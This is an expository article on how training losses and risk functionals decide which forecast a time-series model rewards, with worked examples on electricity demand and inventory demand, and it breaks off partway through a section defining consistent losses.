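# When a forecasting model minimises its training risk and is still not the model its designer wanted

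## Forecasts, losses and the risk a model is trained to minimise

Time-series forecasting estimates future values of a quantity, such as electricity load, rainfall or a share price, from its past values. Most forecasting models today are functions with adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters to make the average penalty for error on past data small. The designer usually wants more than a low average penalty. A model can reach the lowest average available and still produce forecasts that are unfit for their purpose.

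Suppose the next move of a series is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and its past does not help predict which. Under squared error, a forecast $z$ has an average penalty of $1+z^2$. The best forecast is therefore 0, with an average penalty of 1, even though the series never moves by 0. A forecast of +1 or −1 is exactly right half the time but misses by 2 the other half, so its average penalty is 2. The forecast of 0 suits an accountant adding up thousands of such moves, but not an engineer who has to size a buffer for the next move, because the series moves by a full unit every time.

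### Windows, horizons and kinds of forecast

At time $t$ a forecasting model receives the last $L$ values, $X=(x_{t-L+1},\dots,x_t)$, and forecasts the next $H$ values, $Y=(x_{t+1},\dots,x_{t+H})$, where $H$ is the horizon. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, uses this set-up and notes that the well-known transformer forecasters (neural networks of the type behind language models) share it. The model is a function $f$ that turns $L$ numbers into $H$ numbers, and its output is a point forecast, meaning one value for each future step.

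Models often forecast many series at once. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly data on 1,000 US shares, so there are 1,000 forecasts each hour. An investor may care more about how the forecasts rank the shares than about any single value.

A predictive distribution gives the probabilities of the possible future values instead of one value. For the ±1 series, the correct distribution gives each outcome a probability of one half, which is the information the engineer lacked. *Expectations vs. Realities* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) points out that anyone who needs a single number must still choose a rule for getting it from the distribution, such as taking the mean or drawing a sample.

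Both kinds of forecast are in use. Wan and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, large models pre-trained on many sorts of series, and found fifteen that disclose a forecasting loss. Four train on squared error or something close to it, six train on losses that target chosen quantiles, and five fit a whole distribution.

### Loss, risk and empirical risk

A loss $\ell(y,\hat y)$ is the penalty for one forecast $\hat y$ once the outcome $y$ is known. With several future steps the squared loss adds up the squared misses:

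$$\ell(Y,f(X))=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\bigl(x_{t+h}-f_h(X)\bigr)^2 .$$

The risk of a model is its expected loss over the outcomes it will meet,

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,f(X))\bigr].$$

Nobody can compute this number, since it depends on the unknown distribution of the future. Training replaces it with the average over $n$ past pairs of window and outcome, the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(Y_i,f(X_i)).$$

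Picking the model with the smallest $\hat R$ from some family of candidates is empirical risk minimisation.

The textbook theory behind this step assumes that the training pairs are independent draws from the distribution the model will later face. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, remarks that these assumptions never hold in practice. Time series violate independence because successive windows overlap and each value depends on earlier ones. Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas (2021), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Time Series*, studied one-step-ahead forecasts of a stationary series (one whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time). They proved that empirical risk minimisation still approaches the best risk attainable within its model family as the record lengthens, even if the family does not contain the process that produced the data. This guarantee covers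 only risk, not other properties of the forecasts, and it no longer holds if the series changes its behaviour after training.

### The mean is one choice among several

A model in use produces a distribution of losses, small on some days and large on others. Training minimises a single number, so someone has to choose a rule, called a risk functional, that reduces the distribution to that number. The expectation in $R(f)$ is such a common choice that many descriptions of a model give the loss but don't mention the averaging.

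Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, survey the alternatives and argue that a designer ought to begin by asking "what makes for a desirable loss distribution?" Their generalised learning problem leaves the loss and the model family as they are and frees up the rest. Let $C$ be any rule that maps a distribution of losses to a number, let $D$ be the set of values of $C$ that the designer would accept, and let $\hat f$ be the trained model. The task is to achieve

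$$\mathbf{P}\bigl\{C(\hat f)\in D\bigr\}\ge 1-\delta ,$$

where the probability is over the random training data and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. Ordinary training is the special case in which $C$ is the mean and $D$ contains everything up to a little above the lowest mean available. The survey's case for going further rests on situations in which a good average hides a bad result: rare catastrophic events, small classes in unbalanced data, groups of people whom the data under-represent.

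The best-known alternative is the tail average, which the literature calls conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or expected shortfall. It is the mean of the worst fraction $\tau$ of the losses. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, write it in the form that makes it possible to optimise:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau=\min_{v}\Bigl\{v+\tfrac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\ell-v)_+\bigr]\Bigr\},$$

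where $(\cdot)_+$ sets negative values to zero, so that only losses above the threshold $v$ count. At $\tau=1$ this is the ordinary mean, and as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case. On a sample it amounts to averaging the largest losses and ignoring the others.

The ±1 series shows how much the choice of functional can matter. The loss throughout this table is squared error. The lower median is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below at least half the time.

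| Forecast | Loss in the two cases | Mean | Average of the worse half | Lower median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.5 | 0.25 and 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| +1 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The mean and the tail average both favour 0, the tail average more strongly. The lower median favours +1 (or −1), because it does not depend on how large the losses are in the worse half of cases. Changing only the functional therefore replaces a forecast that is never right with one that is right half the time.

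The choice of risk matters even for a forecaster who would otherwise report honest probabilities. Löhr and colleagues give the example of two outcomes with true probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, scored by the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Reporting the true probabilities minimises the average loss. If only losses above one half count, however, the best report becomes roughly 0.61 and 0.39. A probability of about 0.61 on the likelier outcome gives a loss of one half when that outcome occurs, which no longer counts, so the forecaster can put all the remaining probability on the unlikely outcome to reduce the loss if it occurs.

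The choice of functional can make no difference. If the loss is 1 for a wrong call and 0 for a right one, as in forecasting whether a price will rise or fall, the error rate is the mean loss and fixes the entire distribution of losses. Holland (2024), in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, shows that a model with the lowest error rate then also has the lowest tail average and the lowest value of every quantile. Minimising the tail average instead of the mean can help when losses vary in size. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) trains point forecasts that feed into decisions such as a route or a portfolio, and minimises the tail average of the regret, the amount by which the decision falls short of the best one in hindsight. The worst regrets fell substantially when the uncertain quantities differed in how heavy their tails were.

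### Training signal and statement of purpose

People use the word "loss" for two things that need not go together. One is a signal used in training. The algorithm calculates how the loss would change with each parameter and shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it. For this role, the formula needs little more than usable slopes.

The loss's other role is to state what the designer wants, on the understanding that a lower loss means a better forecast for the purpose at hand. Bach writes that in principle the final user imposes the loss, since that is how people will evaluate the model. One loss could then serve both roles, but in practice designers often train on a different one for convenience. A trader may care only about the direction of the next move, but a tiny change in a parameter almost never turns a wrong call into a right one, so the right-or-wrong loss is flat nearly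 everywhere and gives the algorithm no slope to follow. Engineers therefore train on a smooth substitute. Holland describes the general tension between the metrics people would like to optimise at test time and the ones they do optimise in training.

The same ambiguity causes trouble in AI alignment, where some researchers would stop describing a loss as "aligned" with a goal. They advise designers to state the behaviour they want in plain terms, and then to argue separately that training on a given loss will produce it. Others reply that it is still useful to ask whether bad behaviour would receive a high loss. If it would, training will tend to correct it given enough time, and the remaining concerns are that the optimiser gets stuck or that a failure does its damage before training corrects it.

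The reply is quite strong for forecasts, because one can usually work out the answer by computing the unwanted forecast's expected loss and comparing it with the lowest attainable. On the ±1 series, the unwanted forecast of 0 has the lowest attainable expected squared error, so no amount of training on that loss will remove it. The advice to state the wanted behaviour first still stands, since otherwise there is no unwanted forecast to test.

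### Why a forecast disappoints

A forecast can be disappointing because the model had too little data or training, or because the model family is too small to contain a good forecaster. It can also be disappointing because of mismatch, where the model is close to the lowest attainable risk but still fails a requirement. A requirement is a checkable statement of something the designer wants from the forecast. A model may have more than one of these problems at once, but their remedies differ.

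Let $R^*$ be the lowest risk that any function of the available past could attain, which statisticians call the Bayes risk. For squared error at a single future step, it equals $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)]$, the average variance that remains in the outcome $Y$ once the past $X$ is known. The excess risk of a model $f$ is $R(f)-R^*$. On the ±1 series, $R^*$ is 1, so the forecast 0 has an excess risk of 0 and the forecast +1 has an excess risk of 1.

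*Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) argues that raw risk is a poor measure of a model because it includes noise that no model can remove. An average squared error of 1.02 is close to the best possible on the ±1 series, but would be very poor on a series where the lowest achievable error is 0.1.

Excess risk itself has parts. Let $\tilde f$ be the model that training delivered, $\hat f$ the exact minimiser of the empirical risk within the family, and $\bar f$ the family member with the lowest true risk. Then

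$$R(\tilde f)-R^*=\underbrace{R(\tilde f)-R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(\bar f)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\bar f)-R^*}_{\text{approximation}} .$$

Too little training increases the optimisation error, too little data increases the estimation error, and too small a model family increases the approximation error. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) takes the optimisation error from Bottou and Bousquet, who argued that when computing time is the main constraint, a rough minimisation on all the data can beat a precise one on a subsample.

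Bach fits polynomials to 20 noisy points from a quadratic curve. A constant has a training error of 0.11 and a test error of 0.16, because the family of constants is too small to follow the curve. For a quadratic, the errors are 0.04 and 0.07. A polynomial of degree 14 has a training error of 0.01 and a test error above 9,000. Its family contains the right curve, but 20 points are too few to find it. A model can therefore have a low training risk and a very high risk. More data would fix this failure, so it is not a mismatch.

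The noise floor of a series depends on what the forecaster knows. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) shows that the expected log loss equals the uncertainty that remains given the declared information, plus a penalty for the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. One of the paper's examples is a series with a 12-step seasonal cycle and a forecaster who sees only the latest value. One step ahead, that value can reduce the expected log loss by at most 0.14 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The maximum reduction falls to 0.0004 nats around six steps ahead and rises to 0.49 at twelve. At six steps, a longer window can include the value from the same point in the previous cycle, which alone allows a reduction of at least 0.49 nats. Adding information in this way lowers the noise floor, which better training on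 the old information cannot do.

In real data the floor is unknown, and estimates of it are rough. *Exploring Accuracy Law for Deep Time Series Forecasters* (2025) fits a curve relating the complexity of a series to the lowest error that deep models have achieved on it. By this measure, models have probably reached the limit for nearly all variables in four standard benchmark sets (ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange-Rate). The curve summarises the performance of existing models, so it is weaker evidence than a proven floor. If it is roughly right, models have little excess risk left to remove on these benchmarks. Any remaining fault in the forecasts would then more likely come from the objective than the network.

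More data, longer training and a larger family of models all work by reducing excess risk. For squared error at one step, the excess risk is the average squared distance between the model's forecast and the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given the past. Better training therefore brings the forecast closer to that mean, even if the mean fails the designer's requirement. Green and colleagues and Andreoletti both conclude that where the past gives little information about the future, successful training with squared error should produce flat or over-smooth forecasts. With a larger network and ten more years of data, a model of the ±1 series might move its forecast from 0.03 to 0.001.

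## Writing down what a good forecast is before choosing a loss

Weather forecasters and the people who use their forecasts often disagree about which forecasts are good. In *What is a good forecast?*, Allan Murphy (1993) traced many of these disputes to different meanings of "good" and distinguished three. Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between forecasts and events. Value is the benefit people get from using the forecasts in their decisions.

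A forecast can do well on any one of these and badly on another. Suppose a forecaster with a faulty weather map honestly reports a 20% chance of rain every day, in a season when it rains on half the days. The forecasts are consistent, but their quality is poor. If a colleague believes the same map but publishes 50% out of caution, those forecasts are less consistent but have better quality.

*Forecast verification*, a guide by a World Meteorological Organization working group (JWGFVR), gives two examples of how a forecast's quality and value can differ. In the first, a model predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region, and storms occur there but in different spots. Most standard measures would rate the forecast as poor, yet it could be very useful to someone preparing the public forecast. In the second, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but has little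 value.

Consistency and value can conflict when forecasting fog at an airport. A forecaster who thinks fog is unlikely may still serve the airport better by forecasting it, because unexpected fog costs far more than a false alarm. Publishing a probability of fog, such as 20%, would remove the conflict, because the airport could then choose the probability at which it acts.

A trained model has no beliefs for its forecasts to match. In *Extreme Weather Bench*, a set of test cases for weather models, McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026) note that consistency has no formal definition for models that output one value. A designer can instead check whether the output is the feature of the predictive distribution that they asked for, such as its mean. Murphy listed nine aspects of forecast quality, including bias, accuracy and sharpness (the tendency to forecast extreme values), and warned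 that a forecast's value may not rise steadily with its quality unless people take these different aspects into account.

### Seven kinds of requirement

Most of what designers want from a forecast falls into seven kinds, and each has its typical users.

- A stated target summary. A shop that accepts running out of bread on one day in ten needs the 90th percentile of daily sales. Its accountant needs the mean.
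- Realistic variability. An engineer choosing the size of a battery needs forecasts that swing as widely as real demand does.
- A realistic path across time steps. An emergency manager facing a tropical cyclone needs to know how fast it will strengthen, and when and where it will reach land.
- Correct ordering across series. An investor picking 50 shares out of 1,000 needs the best ones at the top of the list, even if the forecast returns are all too high.
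- Accuracy on rare extremes. The operator of a local electricity grid wants warnings of overloaded cables. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) judges forecasts by precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of overloads that had a warning), because average errors alone have little practical relevance for this user.
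- Sound long simulations. A water company planning for drought runs a rainfall model forward for decades. The simulated droughts must be as long and as frequent as real ones.
- Low cost of decisions. A railway needs enough staff at each station for passengers who have asked for assistance. *Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Passenger Assistance Demand for Rail Station Workforce Planning* (2026) penalises forecasts that are too low more heavily, since too few staff can leave a passenger without help, while too many mainly waste money. It also sets a separate error tolerance for each station, according to how flexible the staffing is there.

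### What a single number can and cannot do

A point forecast can meet several of these requirements separately, but it can't meet them all at once because some call for different numbers. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows what goes wrong when nobody states the target summary. In its simulation, three people forecast a volatile asset value each day. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and reports the true conditional mean. The optimist always reports 5, and the pessimist always reports 0.05.

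Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lowest average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist has the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the next lowest of 0.97, and the optimist has the lowest error as a fraction of the forecast. The rankings differ partly because the asset's predictive distribution is skewed. Its median is less than half its mean, so no single number can be both. Gneiting concludes that a forecaster needs to know in advance either the loss or which summary of the distribution to forecast, such as the mean or median.

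The same difficulty arises when errors are symmetric. A forecast equal to the mean then falls below the outcome half the time, so an electricity operator who wants demand to exceed the forecast in only one hour in 200 needs a second, higher forecast.

Realistic variability also conflicts with minimising squared error. Green and colleagues prove that if the past leaves any uncertainty about the future, no point forecast can both minimise squared error and have the same overall distribution as the outcomes. Matching just the variance raises the error by an amount that depends on how predictable the series is. If the outcomes have a variance of 1 and the past explains 64% of it, the conditional mean has a variance of 0.64 and an average squared error of 0.36. Multiplying its deviations from the overall average by 1.25 restores the variance to 1 and raises the error only to 0.40. If the past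 explains just 4%, the multiplier has to be 5, and the error rises from 0.96 to 1.60. Drawing one value at random from the true predictive distribution matches the full distribution of outcomes, but raises the error further, to 0.72 in the first case and 1.92 in the second.

Forecasting a sequence of values raises a further problem. Suppose tomorrow's demand will have one spike of 10 units, at 18:00 or 19:00 with equal chance, and will otherwise be zero. The mean forecast is 5 at both hours, which gets the total right but halves the peak. A separate forecast of the day's peak would fix that, but separate probabilities for each hour would not, because they could also fit a day on which both hours spike or neither does. To rule out such days, the forecaster has to give probabilities for whole days. Similarly, the water company needs many simulated rainfall series, since a single series of average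 rainfall contains no droughts.

A requirement to predict rare events should be paired with a limit on false alarms. The working group's guide gives an invented year of rain forecasts in which 105 days are wet. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and is right on 82 of them, so the hit rate is 78% and 32% of those forecasts are false alarms. Predicting rain every day would satisfy a designer who asked only for hits, because the hit rate would be 100%, but the forecast would be useless and 71% of its predictions would be false alarms.

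Ordering the shares correctly is easier to combine with other aims. Accurate forecasts of each share's mean return also rank the shares by mean return. A correct ranking does not guarantee accurate forecasts, since dividing every forecast by 100 preserves the ranking but makes the levels wrong.

A single number can also be enough for a decision if there is one user with clear costs. A shop that loses £9 for each item it is short and £1 for each item left unsold does best to stock the 90th percentile of demand. Users with other costs need other percentiles, and a predictive distribution can supply them all. For users who act at an unknown threshold, *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes weighting the plausible thresholds and averaging the score over them.

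Ordinary error measures are at best a rough guide to the value of decisions based on a forecast. Economists have reported little connection between how accurate interest-rate forecasts are and how much profit comes from trading on them. Gneiting (2012), in a talk also called *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, attributes this finding to poor evaluation methods. His student repeated the best-known study with better methods and found correlations of 0.37 to 0.65 between two error measures and the profits of four trading rules. Gneiting calls these correlations substantial, but they are too low for a designer to treat a small error as proof that a forecast is profitable.

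### A specification for electricity demand

Every morning Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) forecasts the next day's national demand. NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026) measures the forecast by its average absolute error over half-hour periods. The error was 813 MW in July 2026, compared with a five-year average of 525 MW for that month. Demand ranged from 12.9 to 31.0 GW, and the largest error was 4.1 GW.

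This measure treats a forecast 1 GW too low the same as one 1 GW too high, but the two errors have very different consequences for grid operators. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, a study of California, Hong and Lee (2026) explain that a high forecast wastes fuel and money but rarely threatens supply. A low one can force the operator to buy emergency power, often at more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour, or even to cut customers off.

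A good daily electricity-demand forecast could be specified as follows. The tolerances are illustrative, and a real operator would set them from its own costs.

- User: the engineer who decides at 10:00 which power stations and how much reserve to schedule for tomorrow.
- Information: all demand and weather data available at 09:00.
- Horizon: the 48 half-hours of the next day, which begin 14 hours after the decision and end 38 hours after it.
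- Outputs: mean demand for each half-hour (the central forecast), an upper level that demand should exceed 0.5% of the time, a 90% range for the day's peak, and 100 simulated days.
- Weights: half-hours between 16:00 and 20:00 count double in the accuracy score.

| Requirement | Tolerance | Test on a year not used in training | Does a failure raise the squared error of the central forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
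| Accurate mean | Weighted squared error at least 20% below that of repeating last week's demand | Compare the two scores | Yes |
| No lasting bias | Average error within 100 MW over the year, and within 300 MW for each season and time of day | Average the errors, keeping their signs | Yes, but only slightly |
| Enough reserve | Demand above the upper level in 0.25% to 1% of half-hours | Count the cases | No |
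| No needless reserve | Upper level on average at most 3,000 MW above the central forecast | Average the gap | No |
| Reliable daily peak | Peak inside its range on 85% to 95% of days, with an average range of at most 3,000 MW | Count the days and average the widths | No |
| Realistic climbs | Spread of the day's largest three-hour rise within 10% of the real spread | Compare simulated and real days | No |
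| Punctuality | Published by 10:00 on all but one day a year | Check the publication log | No |

The central forecast is a mean because the engineer adds up half-hours to get the energy needed for the day, and the sum of the half-hourly means is the mean of the daily total, which is not generally true of medians. Minimising NESO's absolute error would give the median instead. Doubling the weight of the evening leaves the mean as the best forecast for each half-hour and only affects which errors a limited model reduces first. But giving more weight to half-hours in which demand turned out high would push the best forecast above the mean.

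Squared error includes bias, but a small bias hardly changes it. If the root mean squared error is 1,000 MW, an added bias of 100 MW raises it only to 1,005 MW. A designer who cares about a bias of that size therefore has to test for it separately.

Each of the two reserve requirements helps catch forecasts that meet only the other. Hong and Lee measured the extra capacity that would cover 99.5% of the shortfalls, and found that models with similar percentage errors could need quite different amounts. Training on several quantiles at once appeared to reduce the risk of large shortfalls, but only by raising the whole forecast, from an average of 109 MW too high to 1,862 MW too high. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety", and a limit on bias would have exposed it.

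The row on climbs reflects the growth of solar power. On 12 July 2026, Britain had its highest solar output of the month, and demand reached its lowest point of the month just before noon. As the sun goes down on such a day, the engineer has to replace the lost output quickly, and a forecast that is accurate on average may still understate how quickly it must be replaced.

### Revising the specification without favouring a model

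Designers often discover what they want only after a forecast fails. NESO reports that its new solar models do well under clear or overcast skies but still need improvement for changing conditions. The specification has no requirement for days of broken cloud, and the engineer might not think of one until a forecast failed on such a day. This is a good reason to revise a specification, but not to do without one, because it is hard to distinguish a newly discovered need from an excuse for a favourite model if nobody has written down the original aims.

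The designer should therefore revise the requirements in response to harm to the user, such as running short of reserve on three cloudy afternoons, and not because a new model looks better on some measure. The designer can then set the test and the tolerance before scoring any candidate, and use data from a later period than the one that exposed the fault. Every candidate, including the current model, should be scored against both the old requirements and the new ones.

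The broken-cloud test should include every day for which the morning's weather forecast gave broken cloud, not just the days on which the current model failed. McGovern and colleagues describe a similar problem, the "forecaster's dilemma", in which a system can score well by predicting disaster too often if the test includes only disasters that happened. To reduce this problem, they add marginal events to their heat-wave, freeze and storm cases.

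It also helps to try a new test on forecasts that are obviously bad. In Gneiting's example, a pessimist who always forecast 0.05 scored about 18 times better on absolute percentage error than a forecaster who gave the true mean, which shows that the measure is a poor one for that asset.

A preference drawn from one period may not suit the next. In *Incorporating risk preferences in forecast selection*, Kourentzes and Svetunkov (2025) chose between models by their performance on the hardest cases instead of on average. This improved forecasts of daily sales for 883 products, especially at longer horizons. But choosing by the easiest cases worked better for tourist flows disrupted by Covid-19.

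NESO has shown how to change a performance measure openly. It compares the cost of balancing supply and demand with a benchmark. For the plan period that began in April 2026, it introduced a new method for calculating that benchmark and published the changes and its reasons for them. The method uses more than 1,000 daily data points instead of 36 monthly ones, and a new measure of wind. The new benchmark has not made NESO's performance look good, since its costs from April to July were £1,167 million against a benchmark of £1,096 million.

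If two requirements conflict, the designer can decide in advance how much of one to give up for the other. Green and colleagues recommend keeping every model whose squared error is within a set margin of the best, then choosing the one whose forecasts have the distribution closest to that of the outcomes. Across nine real datasets, a 5% margin allowed a median improvement of 17.3% in that match, although the gain exceeded the loss of accuracy in only about 31% of cases. They say the margin should reflect how much the lost accuracy matters to the user. A designer who sets the margin after seeing the scores can always make it wide enough to include the model they already prefer.

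## Working out which forecast a loss rewards

A designer with a written specification can check a loss against it before training. The designer takes a predictive distribution for one future value, such as next week's sales, and finds the forecast with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. The designer then compares this forecast with the target summary in the specification. If the two differ, better training on that loss will bring the model closer to the wrong number.

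It is enough to study one forecast at a time, because the risk is an average over all the pasts that the model may see:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y,f(X))\mid X\bigr]\Bigr].$$

A flexible model can choose its forecast for each past $X$ separately, so it minimises the risk by minimising the expected loss given each $X$. To find out which forecast the loss rewards, the designer can do the same minimisation with a plausible predictive distribution, since the true one is unknown. This distribution should be skewed if the data are, because the mean and median of a symmetric distribution are equal, and the designer couldn't tell which of them the loss rewards.

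Suppose a shop sells a product whose weekly demand is 1, 2 or 10 units, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4.

### Squared error rewards the mean

Let $\mu$ be the mean of $Y$ and $z$ the forecast. Writing the miss as $Y-z=(Y-\mu)+(\mu-z)$, squaring it and taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-z)^2\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+2(\mu-z)\,\mathbb{E}[Y-\mu]+(\mu-z)^2=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+(\mu-z)^2 .$$

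The middle term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero. The variance does not depend on the forecast, so the expected loss is lowest only at $z=\mu$. This holds for any distribution with a finite variance.

When the forecaster knows the past $X$, the same argument applies to the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$. Averaging the last term over all pasts gives the excess risk, as stated in the first section. For a forecast of several future steps, the squared loss is a sum over the steps, so the best forecast for each step is that step's conditional mean.

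For the shop, the mean is $0.3\times1+0.3\times2+0.4\times10=4.9$ units and the variance is 17.49. A forecast of 2 has an expected squared error of $17.49+2.9^2=25.9$.

### Absolute error, quantile loss and percentage error

Under absolute error, raising the forecast $z$ slightly increases the miss for every outcome at or below $z$ and reduces it by the same amount for every outcome above $z$. This lowers the expected loss as long as more than half of the probability lies above $z$, so the best forecast is the median. For the shop, 70% of the probability lies above a forecast between 1 and 2 units, so the expected loss falls as the forecast rises. Only 40% lies above a forecast between 2 and 10 units, so the expected loss rises again and is lowest at 2 units.

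The quantile loss at level $\alpha$ is $\alpha$ for each unit by which the forecast is too low and $1-\alpha$ for each unit by which it is too high. Per unit of increase, raising the forecast $z$ slightly reduces the expected loss by $\alpha$ times the probability above $z$ and adds $1-\alpha$ times the probability at or below $z$. These amounts are equal when the probability at or below $z$ is $\alpha$, which defines the $\alpha$-quantile. At $\alpha=0.9$, the loss per unit is nine times as large when the forecast is too low as when it is too high. This is the same ratio as the costs of the shop in the previous section that does best to stock the 90th percentile. Only 60% of the probability lies at or below 2 units, so the best forecast is 10.

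Absolute percentage error divides each miss by the outcome. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|Y-z|}{Y}\right]=\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{y}\,|y-z| ,$$

which is an expected absolute error with $p(y)/y$ in place of the probabilities $p(y)$. The best forecast is therefore the median of the distribution reweighted by $1/y$. The shop's new weights are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.04, or 61%, 31% and 8% of their total. The outcome of 1 unit has more than half of the weight, so it is the median. Demand of 10 units, the likeliest outcome, has almost no influence.

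The next table gives the expected loss of four forecasts: the mean, the median, the best forecast for percentage error, and the most likely value. The last column is the probability that the forecast is not exactly right.

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Quantile loss, level 0.9 | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | **17.49** | 4.08 | 181% | 2.04 | 1.0 |
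| 2 | 25.90 | **3.50** | 62% | 2.91 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 32.70 | 3.90 | **51%** | 3.51 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 43.50 | 5.10 | 390% | **0.51** | **0.6** |

Percentage error favours low forecasts because a forecast between zero and the outcome can miss by at most 100%, while a forecast above the outcome can miss by any percentage. In a week with demand of 1, a forecast of 10 misses by 900%, but in a week with demand of 10, a forecast of 1 misses by only 90%. A shop that stocked 1 unit a week because that forecast had the lowest percentage error would meet about a fifth of its demand.

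### Other losses, weights and the Huber compromise

| Loss | Formula | Summary it rewards | Best forecast for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(y-z)^2$ | Mean | 4.9 |
| Absolute error | $\lvert y-z\rvert$ | Median | 2 |
| Quantile loss | $\alpha(y-z)$ if $y>z$, otherwise $(1-\alpha)(z-y)$ | $\alpha$-quantile | 10 at $\alpha=0.9$ |
| Absolute percentage error | $\lvert y-z\rvert/y$ | Median after reweighting by $1/y$ | 1 |
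| Relative error | $\lvert y-z\rvert/z$ | Median after reweighting by $y$ | 10 |
| Squared error weighted by the outcome | $y(y-z)^2$ | $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]/\mathbb{E}[Y]$ | 8.5 |
| Huber loss | Squared for small misses, linear for large ones | A value between median and mean | 3.5 at threshold 3 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 if exactly right, otherwise 1 | Most likely value (counts only) | 10 |

Several rows follow from a theorem proved by Gneiting. If a loss rewards some summary of a distribution $p(y)$, then the same loss multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome rewards that summary of the distribution with probabilities proportional to $w(y)p(y)$. For example, a designer who weights squared errors by demand, to take busy weeks more seriously, moves the shop's best forecast from 4.9 to 8.5.

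The Huber loss is half the squared miss up to a threshold $a$ and grows linearly beyond it. Its best forecast is the one for which the probability-weighted misses above and below are equal after each miss is capped at $a$. With a threshold of 3, the best forecast is 3.5. The outcome 10 is 6.5 above that forecast, so its miss is capped at 3 and contributes $0.4\times3=1.2$. The outcomes 1 and 2 are below the forecast by 2.5 and 1.5, and together contribute $0.3\times2.5+0.3\times1.5=1.2$. A very small threshold gives nearly the median, and any threshold of at least 5.1 gives the mean.

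*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) explains why the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted Huber loss for temperature forecasts. The bureau had asked its forecasters for single values but had no policy on which summary to give. Staff thought the public would prefer five errors of 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C, which rules out absolute error. They also judged that an error of 9°C and a perfect forecast were better than errors of 8°C and 4°C, which rules out squared error. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C is consistent with both judgements. Choosing it also indirectly settled which summary forecasters should report, a value between the mean and the median that few users would think to request.

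### Demand that is usually zero

Many products sell nothing in most weeks, so their median weekly demand is zero and absolute error rewards forecasting zero every week. That forecast is useless for deciding how much to stock, but no model can beat it on that loss unless past data identify some weeks in which a sale is more likely than not.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulates such a product. Demand occurs with probability 0.3 in each period and averages 5 units when it does, so the overall mean is 1.5. A permanent forecast of zero has an expected absolute error of 1.5, against about 2.1 for a forecast of the mean. The paper tests TimesFM-3, a forecasting model that Google released in August 2026, whose point forecast is a median. The model's absolute error was 22% to 26% below that of the best general-purpose classical method, but the all-zero forecast had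 a still lower error at every length of history. The model's forecasts were also low enough to imply persistent stock-outs.

TimesFM-3 also outputs nine quantiles. When Ebrahim and colleagues averaged these to get the point forecast, the bias almost disappeared and the squared error fell, but the absolute error rose to about that of the classical methods. The table gives the ranges over four lengths of history, with each error scaled by that of a simple benchmark.

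| Forecast | Scaled absolute error | Scaled root squared error | Scaled bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 | −0.72 to −0.67 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 | −0.67 to −0.57 |
| TimesFM-3, average of quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Mean of past demand | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The second and third rows come from the same trained network. Its apparent advantage over classical methods was due to the choice of summary, not to a better model of demand.

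Real data show the same effect. In *When Does Pooling Pay?*, Bai and Chu (2025) compared methods on five public collections with more than 19,000 series of sparse demand. The all-zero forecast had the lowest absolute error on three of the five. On one of these collections, RAF, it also had a slightly lower average quantile loss than every other method across levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and fell behind only at 0.95 and above. If demand is zero in more than 90% of periods, even its 90th percentile is zero. A designer who switches from absolute error to a quantile loss therefore has to choose a level above the share of periods with zero demand.

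### Consistent losses

A loss $\ell$ is consistent for a target summary $T$ if reporting that summary always gives the lowest expected loss. In symbols, for every predictive distribution $F$ in the class under consideration and every forecast $z$,

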